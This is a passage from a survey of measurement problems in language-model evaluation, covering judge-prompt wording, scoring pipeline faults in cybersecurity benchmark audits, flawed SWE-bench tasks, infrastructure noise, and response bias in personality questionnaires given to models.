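Among judges whose verdicts were repeatable enough, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The average loss was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Much of the difference comes from the rating scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Rewording can't reduce agreement much for a judge that already disagrees with itself often, so they excluded results where repeated verdicts agreed less than 90% of the time.

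These figures do not transfer directly to the study by Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to say whether the reply matched it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes a more similar task, in which five judges rated an answer's correctness against a reference on a scale from 1 to 5. The average kappa across five wordings was 0.47 on this task, compared with 0.89 for repeated runs of a single wording over the whole study. Kappa across wordings ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, so it depended heavily on the judge.

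Rewording could also change which model came first. On one question-answering benchmark, four evaluated models changed positions in 43% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used only 100 examples per task, so models with similar scores could easily change places.

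As with Gemma-2's answers, averages hid much of the instability. On three datasets with human ratings, the correlation between the judge's scores and those ratings was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the default, though individual scores often differed. Averaging scores over five wordings raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset. Subasic and colleagues note that some of this gain may come from judging each answer several times rather than from varying the wording.

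*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check, and varies a single prompt only through typos, line breaks and synonyms. This distinction is reasonable if evaluators publish the exact prompt and always use it, but it does not help when two research groups write their own prompts and then compare scores.

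### How a judge can hide or create a format effect

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct under some prompt. The judge accepts a share α of the wrong answers and rejects a share β of the right ones. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

If the judge's error rates α and β are the same for two prompts, the measured difference between the prompts is the true difference multiplied by (1 − α − β). With both error rates at 10%, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 8. A judge that accepts everything would show no difference. A smaller spread under a judge therefore doesn't by itself show that the original spread was an artifact. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with the students on multiple-choice questions, which rules out judge error as the explanation for the smaller spread on those benchmarks.

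A judge's errors can also differ between prompts. Suppose a model is 60% accurate under both prompts and the judge never rejects a right answer. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers under one prompt and 20% under the other, the scores are 62% and 68%, and the model appears sensitive to the format.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer that combined rules with a model judge flagged unsupported claims. The scorer's F1 was 0.92 on a sample of 288 replies, but the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 replies per prompt, the differences between these error rates were not statistically significant, so Crayton also compared prompts on 300 matched cases. Under the automatic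 scorer, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge led to 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. Under a separate model rater, the difference was 2.3 points and not statistically significant. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both.

Both raters in Crayton's study were language models, so the 2.3-point figure may also be wrong. A stricter check would compare the judge with human readers separately for each prompt. Hua and colleagues report agreement with human readers for each benchmark, but not for each template. Their labels would allow this comparison, but 50 replies per template on each benchmark are enough to detect only large differences in the judge's error rate.

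## Audits of published benchmarks, and errors in the audits

An audit checks every step of a published benchmark, whereas each experiment described so far began with one suspect step, such as the template, the extractor or the judge. The most thorough audit, published by Berriche and colleagues in September 2026, covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with downloadable weights, and four that developers had adapted for cybersecurity.

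### How the audit worked

Berriche and colleagues divided the measurement pipeline into nine settings, including the prompt template, the token limit, the stop sequences, the extractor and the denominator policy. For each benchmark, they compared the documentation of each setting with the released code. Of the 72 settings, 28 matched, 36 were missing from the documentation, and eight had conflicting descriptions in the published materials. The stop sequences were not documented for any benchmark. Anyone who reruns these tests from the documentation alone has to guess more than half of the settings.

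The paper for CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, specifies a temperature of 1, but the released script sets no temperature and in effect ran at zero. The difference had a large effect on Primus-Merged, one of the specialized models, which scored 17.2% at temperature zero and 57.2% with the paper's settings. At zero, the model usually continued the wording of the instructions instead of answering, and random sampling made it more likely to give an answer letter.

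The researchers then checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of failure. They found 34 of the 120 possible combinations of benchmark and failure, with at least two in each benchmark. They measured most of the effects by re-scoring or re-generating outputs, depending on the stage at which the fault occurred. Where they could not isolate a fault, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. That comparison is weaker, because the affected model might have scored lower anyway.

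### A failure at every stage

One question in RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight benchmarks, concerns a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The answer key gives its total length as 60 bytes instead of 52. Berriche and colleagues looked for such errors by flagging questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources and found 238 wrong keys (23.8%). That rate applies only to questions selected because models disagreed with the key, so it is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole.

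CyberMetric's prompt template ends by telling the model to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X is a blank to fill in. Gemma-4 copied "ANSWER: X" verbatim on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec, a specialized model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. With a corrected prompt and a model judge as scorer, Gemma-4 reached 95.2% and Foundation-Sec 85.2%. The audit estimates that Foundation-Sec lost 90.9 percentage points, the gap between its original score and the median of the unaffected models. Its actual gain of 84.2 points is a better estimate, though the change of scorer may have contributed to it.

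RedSage-Bench's script ends a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so every reply was empty and the model scored 0.0%. The score rose to 85.9% when the researchers removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answers. The stop sequence may not account for the whole increase, because the 100-token limit would probably have cut off many replies too.

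The other failure involved SecEval, which allows five tokens per reply. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The script saved the error messages as if they were replies, and the extractor found answer letters in them. A few matched the answer key by chance, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

One task in CTI-Bench asks for the standard category of a software flaw. Gemma-4 mostly returned empty text or repeated a meaningless number, and the scorer could extract a category from only two of its 1,000 replies. Both were right. The scorer excluded the other replies and reported 100%, whereas marking them wrong would have given 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's knowledge. It scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues generated new replies with their own settings.

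The last example compares likelihood scoring with generated answers, a choice the audit classifies under aggregation. On RedSage-Bench, this choice had opposite effects on two models' scores.

| Method | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| Generated replies, read by a text pattern | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| Generated replies, standardized settings and a judge | 86.9% | 87.3% |

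Gemma-4 leads by 27 points in the first row and trails by 40 in the second. The models are almost level in the third row, which averages the audit's five task scores. Neither a general preference for likelihood scoring nor one for scoring generated text would have prevented both errors.

### Changes in the rankings

To see how much such choices affect comparisons, Berriche and colleagues built a *harness*, a program that runs all the benchmarks with common settings but keeps their questions and answer keys. They ranked the ten models on each benchmark under the original pipeline and again under the harness. Nine models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.47 on the security questions from MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six. On the MMLU questions, all four specialized models fell three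 to seven places under the harness.

Each score is uncertain by up to 7.5 points either way because there are only 100 of those MMLU questions. The ten standardized scores all lie between 74% and 90%. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.25 for the correlation. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers held the original ranking fixed when they resampled and did not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs.

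GPT-5.4 was the only model that did not move three places, but this depends on a choice in the audit. Its listed change on SecEval is zero, which is possible only if its "original" rank uses the repaired score of 81.4%. If the audit had used the 0.3% that the released settings produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen nine places, from last to first, and the correlation on SecEval would have been about −0.52 instead of 0.03. The original ranks for RedSage-Bench likewise use Qwen3.6's repaired score. The ranking results therefore leave out two of the most severe failures the audit found.

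### Is the common harness more accurate?

The harness is also a pipeline, and another team could have built one that produced different rankings. Berriche and colleagues accept this, describing the harness as a diagnostic tool and listing four of its design choices that have reasonable alternatives: a model judge extracts the answers, unreadable replies count as wrong, answers earn no partial credit, and models generate text instead of ranking options by likelihood.

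Closer reading of the replies cannot settle some scoring choices, such as whether to give partial credit. In one CTI-Bench task, models must identify the hacker group behind an attack. On one question, Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe, while the key gives SideCopy, a related group. Llama-3.3 scored 44% on the task when only exact identifications counted and 70% when related groups also earned credit. The stricter rule suits someone who wants to name the culprit, while the looser one might suit an analyst who wants a list of leads.

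The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten models tested, so it might have favored its own replies. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded 437,508 stored replies from the other nine models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gave itself only 0.22 points more than Sonnet did. Two people also labeled 120 difficult cases, and GPT-5.4 was right on 113 of them.

Berriche and colleagues also separated the effect of the new replies from the effect of the new scorer. They first scored the original and new replies with the same simple extractor, then scored the new replies with both the extractor and the judge. On AthenaBench, another of the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.34 between the original and new replies and 0.99 between the extractor and the judge, so the new prompts and settings had reordered the models and the judge barely changed the order. The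 new replies had the larger effect on five of the eight benchmarks.

This is a good answer to the objection that the judge created the new rankings. It does not establish that the new rankings are right, since a low correlation shows only that two pipelines disagree. The most convincing evidence comes from individual failures with an obvious fix, such as grading an error message as an answer.

One item in the audit is doubtful. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to rate the severity of software flaws. CTI-Bench reports the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from the correct severity, so lower is better, while AthenaBench reports

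100 × max(0, 1 − MAD/7.7)

so higher is better. The audit attributes shifts of up to five places to this difference in direction. But the formula reverses the order of the numbers without changing which model is better, except for deviations above 7.7, where every score is zero. A reader who knows the direction gets the same ranking from both. The two tasks' different questions and rules for unreadable answers are more likely explanations for the disagreement.

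### Questions that no model seems to solve

Scoring errors can also make questions look harder than they are. This matters for *routing*, in which a program sends each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it well. Routing's possible benefit depends on how many questions a small model fails and a larger one solves. Questions that every available model fails set an upper limit, or "unsolvability ceiling", on what any router can achieve.

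Garg and Sagtani examined this limit in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026). Four Gemma 4 models, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, answered 51,689 questions and requests from six sources. A model judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points. For 17.0% of the questions, no model earned 2 points.

Two of the sources, MMLU and the medical exam benchmark MedQA, have answer keys, which Garg and Sagtani used to compare the judge with a program that extracted the answer letter.

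| Benchmark and model | Judge awarded 2 points | Extracted letter was correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, smallest model | 42.4% | 53.2% |
| MMLU, largest model | 58.3% | 82.1% |
| MedQA, smallest model | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| MedQA, largest model | 88.8% | 83.3% |

On MMLU, the judge often withheld full marks from replies with the right letter. On MedQA, it gave the largest model full marks too often, which the researchers attribute to confident medical prose. As a result, the judge's scores understated the gain from replacing the smallest model with the largest on MMLU (15.9 points, compared with 28.9 by the answer key) and overstated it on MedQA (50.7 points, compared with 40.4).

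Token limits contributed too. They cut off 65% of the replies to MMLU and 57% of those to MedQA, and the judge usually scored unfinished replies 0 or 1. Between 5% and 12% of the MMLU replies, depending on the model, had no readable answer letter. Garg and Sagtani did not repeat the test with a higher limit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Their comparison also uses mismatched denominators, because the judge graded every reply while the letter-based accuracy leaves out unreadable ones. For the smallest model on MMLU, counting unreadable replies as wrong lowers the letter-based accuracy from 53.2% to about 46.6% and shrinks its gap with the judge's score from 10.8 points to 4.2. For the largest model, a gap of about 19 points remains after the same correction, so the judge did underrate it.

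When Garg and Sagtani replaced the judge with the answer key, the estimated share of unsolvable questions fell from 20.5% to 17.9% on MMLU but rose from 3.0% to 16.7% on MedQA, which doesn't fit the conclusion that better scoring consistently reduces unsolvability. Both new figures are the largest model's error rates. A smaller model may have solved some of the questions the largest one missed, so the share that none of the four models solved is probably lower.

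A more direct test used DeepSeek-V3, a model from outside the Gemma family, which solved 46.7% of the MMLU questions and 36.2% of the MedQA questions it received from the supposedly unsolvable group. Language models can therefore solve many of these questions, and the four Gemma models failed on them because of their own limits or the way the researchers tested them.

Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers, which almost always chose the smallest model. They blame this partly on the judge's errors on MMLU. But the routers learned only from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so those errors cannot have affected them. A simpler explanation is that the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training examples. A router trained on random features did just as well as the three routers.

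### Tests as graders of code

Evaluators can grade code by running it, which removes the need to extract an answer or ask a judge. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change. The scorer runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution, along with older tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. The model does not see the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

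OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

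In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details of the developers' solution. In one problem, the model must make a diagram tool read type annotations in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

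About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The flaws could therefore explain much of the slowdown.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the later software version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Contamination and bad tests reinforce each other, because a test that requires an unmentioned name rejects a sound solution from a model that has never seen the original but accepts one from a model that remembers it.

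OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 tasks are broken.

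Some broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check too little and an incomplete solution can pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 are outside the agents' list of broken tasks, so at least 56 of its passes must be on tasks on that list. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorized answers could all produce such passes, and the total score does not separate them from passes that reflect good work.

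Trouble with the computers that run a benchmark can change how many problems are scored. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses the 484 of its 500 problems that the research organization could validate on its own computers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 for o3 and a smaller model. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would solve.

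### Memory limits and repeated runs

In many coding benchmarks the model works as an *agent*, meaning it can run commands, install software and try again after an error. Its score then depends partly on the computer it runs these commands on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The company ran the same Claude model under six settings for computing resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

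Tripling the recommended resources cut the share of attempts lost to infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the resource limit reduced these errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost four points because the agent was now completing tasks with methods that need a lot of memory.

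One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install large data-analysis packages, which use up the memory allowed under the strict limit before the agent has written any of the solution. Others code the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and succeed under either limit. The strict limit is a fair test for a company that plans to run agents on small machines, but a general claim about programming skill should not depend on an unreported memory setting.

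The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic warns that time limits can also matter in some configurations, but reports no measurement of their effect.

These differences come on top of ordinary variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models. A score based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two models are tested once each, the difference between their scores therefore has a standard deviation of at least √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. Averaging more runs would reduce this noise, but not the effect of a memory limit.

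### Faults in an audit's own code

An audit also uses prompts, extractors and scoring rules, and these can fail without any visible sign. In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang recorded the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, on 200 questions per benchmark.

The audit changed each question's format, its wording, or the attribute under test, for example by turning a toxic statement into a harmless one. For each kind of change, Δ is the average size of the change in score. The researchers then calculated

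ratio = Δ(attribute) / max(Δ(format), Δ(wording), 0.01)

A high ratio should mean that the score depends more on the content than on its presentation. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

The first fault was that the program stored the new option labels in a field that the scorer did not read. As a result, 100% of the label changes on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, left the scored prompt unchanged. An earlier check had put the figures at 0.2% and 1.8%, but it had inspected a prompt built by a different file. The audit would have reported that the models were insensitive to label changes, even though the scored prompts never included the new labels.

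An unreliable extractor caused the second fault. It could extract an answer from only 44% of Qwen's replies to TruthfulQA, and it marked the rest wrong. If a change of format made more replies readable, the audit recorded that as a change in the model's answers.

The third fault was scoring that did not match the benchmark's purpose. CrowS-Pairs presents two sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the script treated the more stereotypical one as correct. Mistral's "accuracy" of 99% therefore meant that it almost always preferred the more stereotypical sentence, although the score looked like near-perfect fairness. In TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct answers first, and Qwen scored 100% in one run.

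Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error while fixing the first. For ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements, the new scorer compared the probabilities of two answer words but requested only the 50 most probable tokens, which usually included neither word. The scorer assigned both words zero probability and chose the more common class every time. Changes of format and wording then had no effect, while changing the attribute altered the correct answer and moved the score by 0.2. The ratio would be 0.2/0.01, or 20, which looks like strong evidence that the test measures toxicity, even though the model's judgment played almost no part in the score. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the individual probabilities.

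The fourth fault affected the error bars. The program resampled the original and altered versions of each question separately instead of as a pair, which ignores the correlation between their scores and usually makes the interval too wide. The evidence for this fault is thin because it comes from a third model that the researchers later dropped, and they did not recalculate the same result with the correct method.

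The fifth was a mistake in interpretation. When BBQ replaces one social group with another, a fair model should give the same answer, but the ratio counts the lack of change as a defect. Qwen's answers did not change at all, but it scored 34% on questions with three options, about the same as guessing. A ratio of zero could come from a fair model or from one that could not do the task, and Qwen's low accuracy makes fairness hard to infer.

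Li and colleagues drew up six checks that a result must pass to count as confirmatory. Of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. None could have been confirmatory, because two of the six checks existed only as proposals, so the lack of confirmatory results is not evidence against the five benchmarks. The study shows that such faults occur in practice, but it covered only one set of code and two small models, so it cannot show how common they are.

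The researchers recommend that every audit publish a log of its faults, listing each symptom, its repair, and the affected scores before and after. They argue that readers cannot detect these faults from the reported numbers. This is true of the unread option labels, but readers can detect some errors if an audit reports enough detail. Recalculating the published results for each model reveals both the mismatched denominators in the routing study and the repaired scores in the cybersecurity rankings.

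## Personality and risk questionnaires given to models and to people

A personality questionnaire has no answer key, so an auditor can't look for right answers that were marked wrong. Researchers usually judge such a questionnaire by whether answers to related questions are consistent. They have given language models questionnaires designed for people, found the answers highly consistent, and described models as agreeable, anxious or fond of risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that these profiles mostly reflect how models use the answer scale.

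Fifty-six models answered the IPIP-NEO-300, a list of 300 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5. It measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Their answers were compared with existing answers from 20,993 people. The models also completed 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and these results were compared with those of 1,507 people. Forty-six of the models had downloadable weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model counted as one respondent and saw each item in a new conversation.

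### Forward and reverse items

Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of the trait being measured, while agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging the answers, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that 5 becomes 1 and a high number always means more neuroticism.

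Failing to recode reverse-keyed items can alone create an artifact. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested how well models imitate employees in a Lithuanian workplace survey, in which 13 of the 68 items are reverse-keyed. They had to revise the scoring from their earlier audit to recode the models' answers to those items before comparing them with the recoded human answers. The main conclusion held after the revisions, but the order of the models changed.

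Reverse-keyed items help to detect *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect in human surveys is around 10%. Suppose a respondent answers 4 out of 5 to every item on a neuroticism scale. If all the items are forward-keyed, the respondent scores 4 and looks consistent. If half are reverse-keyed, the answers to those items are recoded as 2, so the average is 3, the middle of the scale, and the mix of 4s and 2s makes the inconsistency obvious.

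Choices between lotteries can work the same way. If the riskier lottery is option B in one problem and option A in the next, someone who likes risk will switch letters, while someone who prefers the letter B will choose it both times.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans toward the high end and negative for one who leans toward the low end. The noise ε differs from item to item.

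Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean answer to the forward items and R is the mean answer to the reverse items before recoding, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs, but the bias enters both with the same sign. Subtracting one equation from the other therefore isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

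b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's mean answer is 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, and its bias is 8.0/2 − 3 = +1.0. The reported score depends on which items the questionnaire contains.

| Items used | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|
| Forward items only | 4.2 |
| Two-thirds forward, one-third reverse | 3.5 |
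| Equal numbers of each | 3.2 |
| Reverse items only, after recoding | 2.2 |

The model looks anxious in the top row and calm in the bottom row, although both rows come from the same answers. In general, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. An evaluator could therefore produce either profile by choosing which items to include.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a 50-item Big Five test. They measured "agree bias" as the mean score on forward items minus the mean recoded score on reverse items, F − (6 − R), which equals 2b. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so b was about 0.3 and 0.75 respectively. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of the people in a sample of about a million.

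### What the correlation between the two means shows

The same equations show why a group of respondents differ from one another. Let σ_θ² be the variance of the trait across respondents and σ_b² the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are independent. The constant 2m has no effect on how F and R vary together, so

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

The covariance between F and R is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves F and R in the same direction.

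Without noise, F and R both have the variance σ_θ² + σ_b². Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation:

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

(1 + ρ)/2 = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

A correlation ρ of −1 means all the differences come from the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means all the differences come from bias. The sign of ρ would have the same meaning even if trait and bias were related, but the formula for the share holds only if they are independent. Noise pulls ρ toward zero, but the effect is negligible here because each Big Five trait has at least 24 items of each kind.

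| Range across the five traits | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse means | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.82 to −0.69 |
| Share of variance from bias | 81% to 90% | 9% to 16% |

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, which is pure response bias. Excluding these models, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of about 78% to 87%.

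### High reliability without a trait

Psychologists usually judge whether a questionnaire's items belong together with *Cronbach's alpha*. For n items with an average correlation r between pairs of recoded answers, it is

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent, but alpha does not show why the items are correlated.

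Under the same response model, the trait makes every pair of recoded items correlate positively. Bias does so only for two items with the same key, and makes items with opposite keys correlate negatively. In a long questionnaire with a share p of reverse-keyed items, the average correlation is approximately

r = (σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)²σ_b²) / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_ε²)

where σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that 60% of the variance in each answer is systematic and 40% is noise. The table compares the average correlation when the systematic part comes entirely from the trait or entirely from bias.

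| Share of reverse-keyed items | Only trait | Only bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.60 | about 0 |

With no reverse-keyed items, trait and bias produce exactly the same alpha, however many people or models answer the questionnaire.

Meyer and colleagues tested this prediction on 29 measures: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. In models, the correlation between a measure's share of reverse-keyed items and its average inter-item correlation was −0.95. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced measures, the average inter-item correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. A negative alpha means the recoded answers tend to contradict one another.

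In people, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency was only −0.41. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-sided measures and more consistent on the balanced ones.

The pattern in the models held when the researchers varied whether a model could see earlier items, whether they read its text or its token probabilities, and which end of the answer scale came first. The correlation was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions they tested, and small and large models gave similar results. Reversing the whole answer scale did not remove the problem. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for only half the items, which might separate trait from bias without rewriting any statements, but they have not tested this.

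One comparison on the risk tasks is less clear because, in the Decisions from Description task, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they could win money and seek it when they could lose money. A respondent with that pattern might choose the same position throughout and appear to have a response bias.

### Models that resemble one another

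A bias share of 90% means that bias accounts for 90% of the differences between models, not 90% of any one model's answer, so the share can be high because the models have similar traits.

For example, suppose the models' true agreeableness averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their bias has a standard deviation of 0.3. The bias share is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%, even though every model is agreeable. If the standard deviations for people are 0.6 for agreeableness and 0.2 for bias, their bias share is 10%. The models' share is nine times as high, but the standard deviation of their bias is only 1.5 times as large. Models could realistically differ this little in agreeableness, because developers train most assistants to be helpful and polite.

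Alpha has the same limitation. It measures how consistently the items rank respondents on a trait, so a group of equally agreeable models could have an alpha near zero on a balanced questionnaire. The results are therefore strong evidence that these questionnaires do not measure differences in personality between models, but weaker evidence that models have no personality in common.

The estimates for individual models cluster near the middle of the scale on all five traits, whereas models with a strong shared personality should score well above the middle on agreeableness or well below it on neuroticism. This makes a strong shared profile unlikely in this group as a whole, but many of the models were small, and the best ones may differ from the rest.

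Meyer and colleagues also argue that a tendency to give socially desirable answers cannot explain their results, because it would raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism and so count as trait variance. This is only partly right, because if training gave every model the same desirable profile, the average trait scores would change but the variance would not increase, and the bias share would not detect the effect. The clustering near the middle is better evidence for their claim.

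### Misread items

A trait estimate near the middle could also result from the model misreading items. Suppose a model's real agreeableness is 4.2, but it responds to the topic of each statement and ignores the direction, so it answers 4.2 on average to both kinds of item. The equations then give a trait of 3.0 and a bias of +1.2, so the model's real disposition appears entirely as bias.

Models are known to handle negation badly, and many reverse-keyed items contain words such as "not". When Meyer and colleagues left out the negated reverse items, the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by only −0.03 to +0.08. This rules out negation as the main cause, but models could still have trouble with opposites such as "keep my cool", which reverse the meaning without a negative word.

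Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė provide some evidence that models have difficulty with reverse-keyed items. They tested 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of writing text. Every model's answers diverged more from people's answers on the reverse-keyed items than on the others. But a general tendency to agree could also cause this.

The direction of the bias is more informative. A model that ignored reversals and described itself as agreeable and calm would have a positive bias on agreeableness and a negative one on neuroticism, while a model that preferred high numbers would have a positive bias on both. Meyer and colleagues report that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire, which fits a preference for part of the scale better than it fits misreading.

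That preference is not always for agreement, since some of the 56 models leaned toward the high end and others toward the low end. Training models to please users therefore does not fully explain it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes/no questions, with some models strongly favoring "yes" and others "no". It also describes Braun's test of 37,975 yes/no question variations, in which models leaned toward "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human bias.

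Because the bias is stable, it is a real regularity in how a model answers, and it may well matter to someone who uses the model to fill in rating scales. The artifact arises when an evaluator calls the bias a personality trait.

### Larger and proprietary models

Among the 46 open models, size was only weakly related to bias. The correlation between a model's absolute bias and the logarithm of its parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait.

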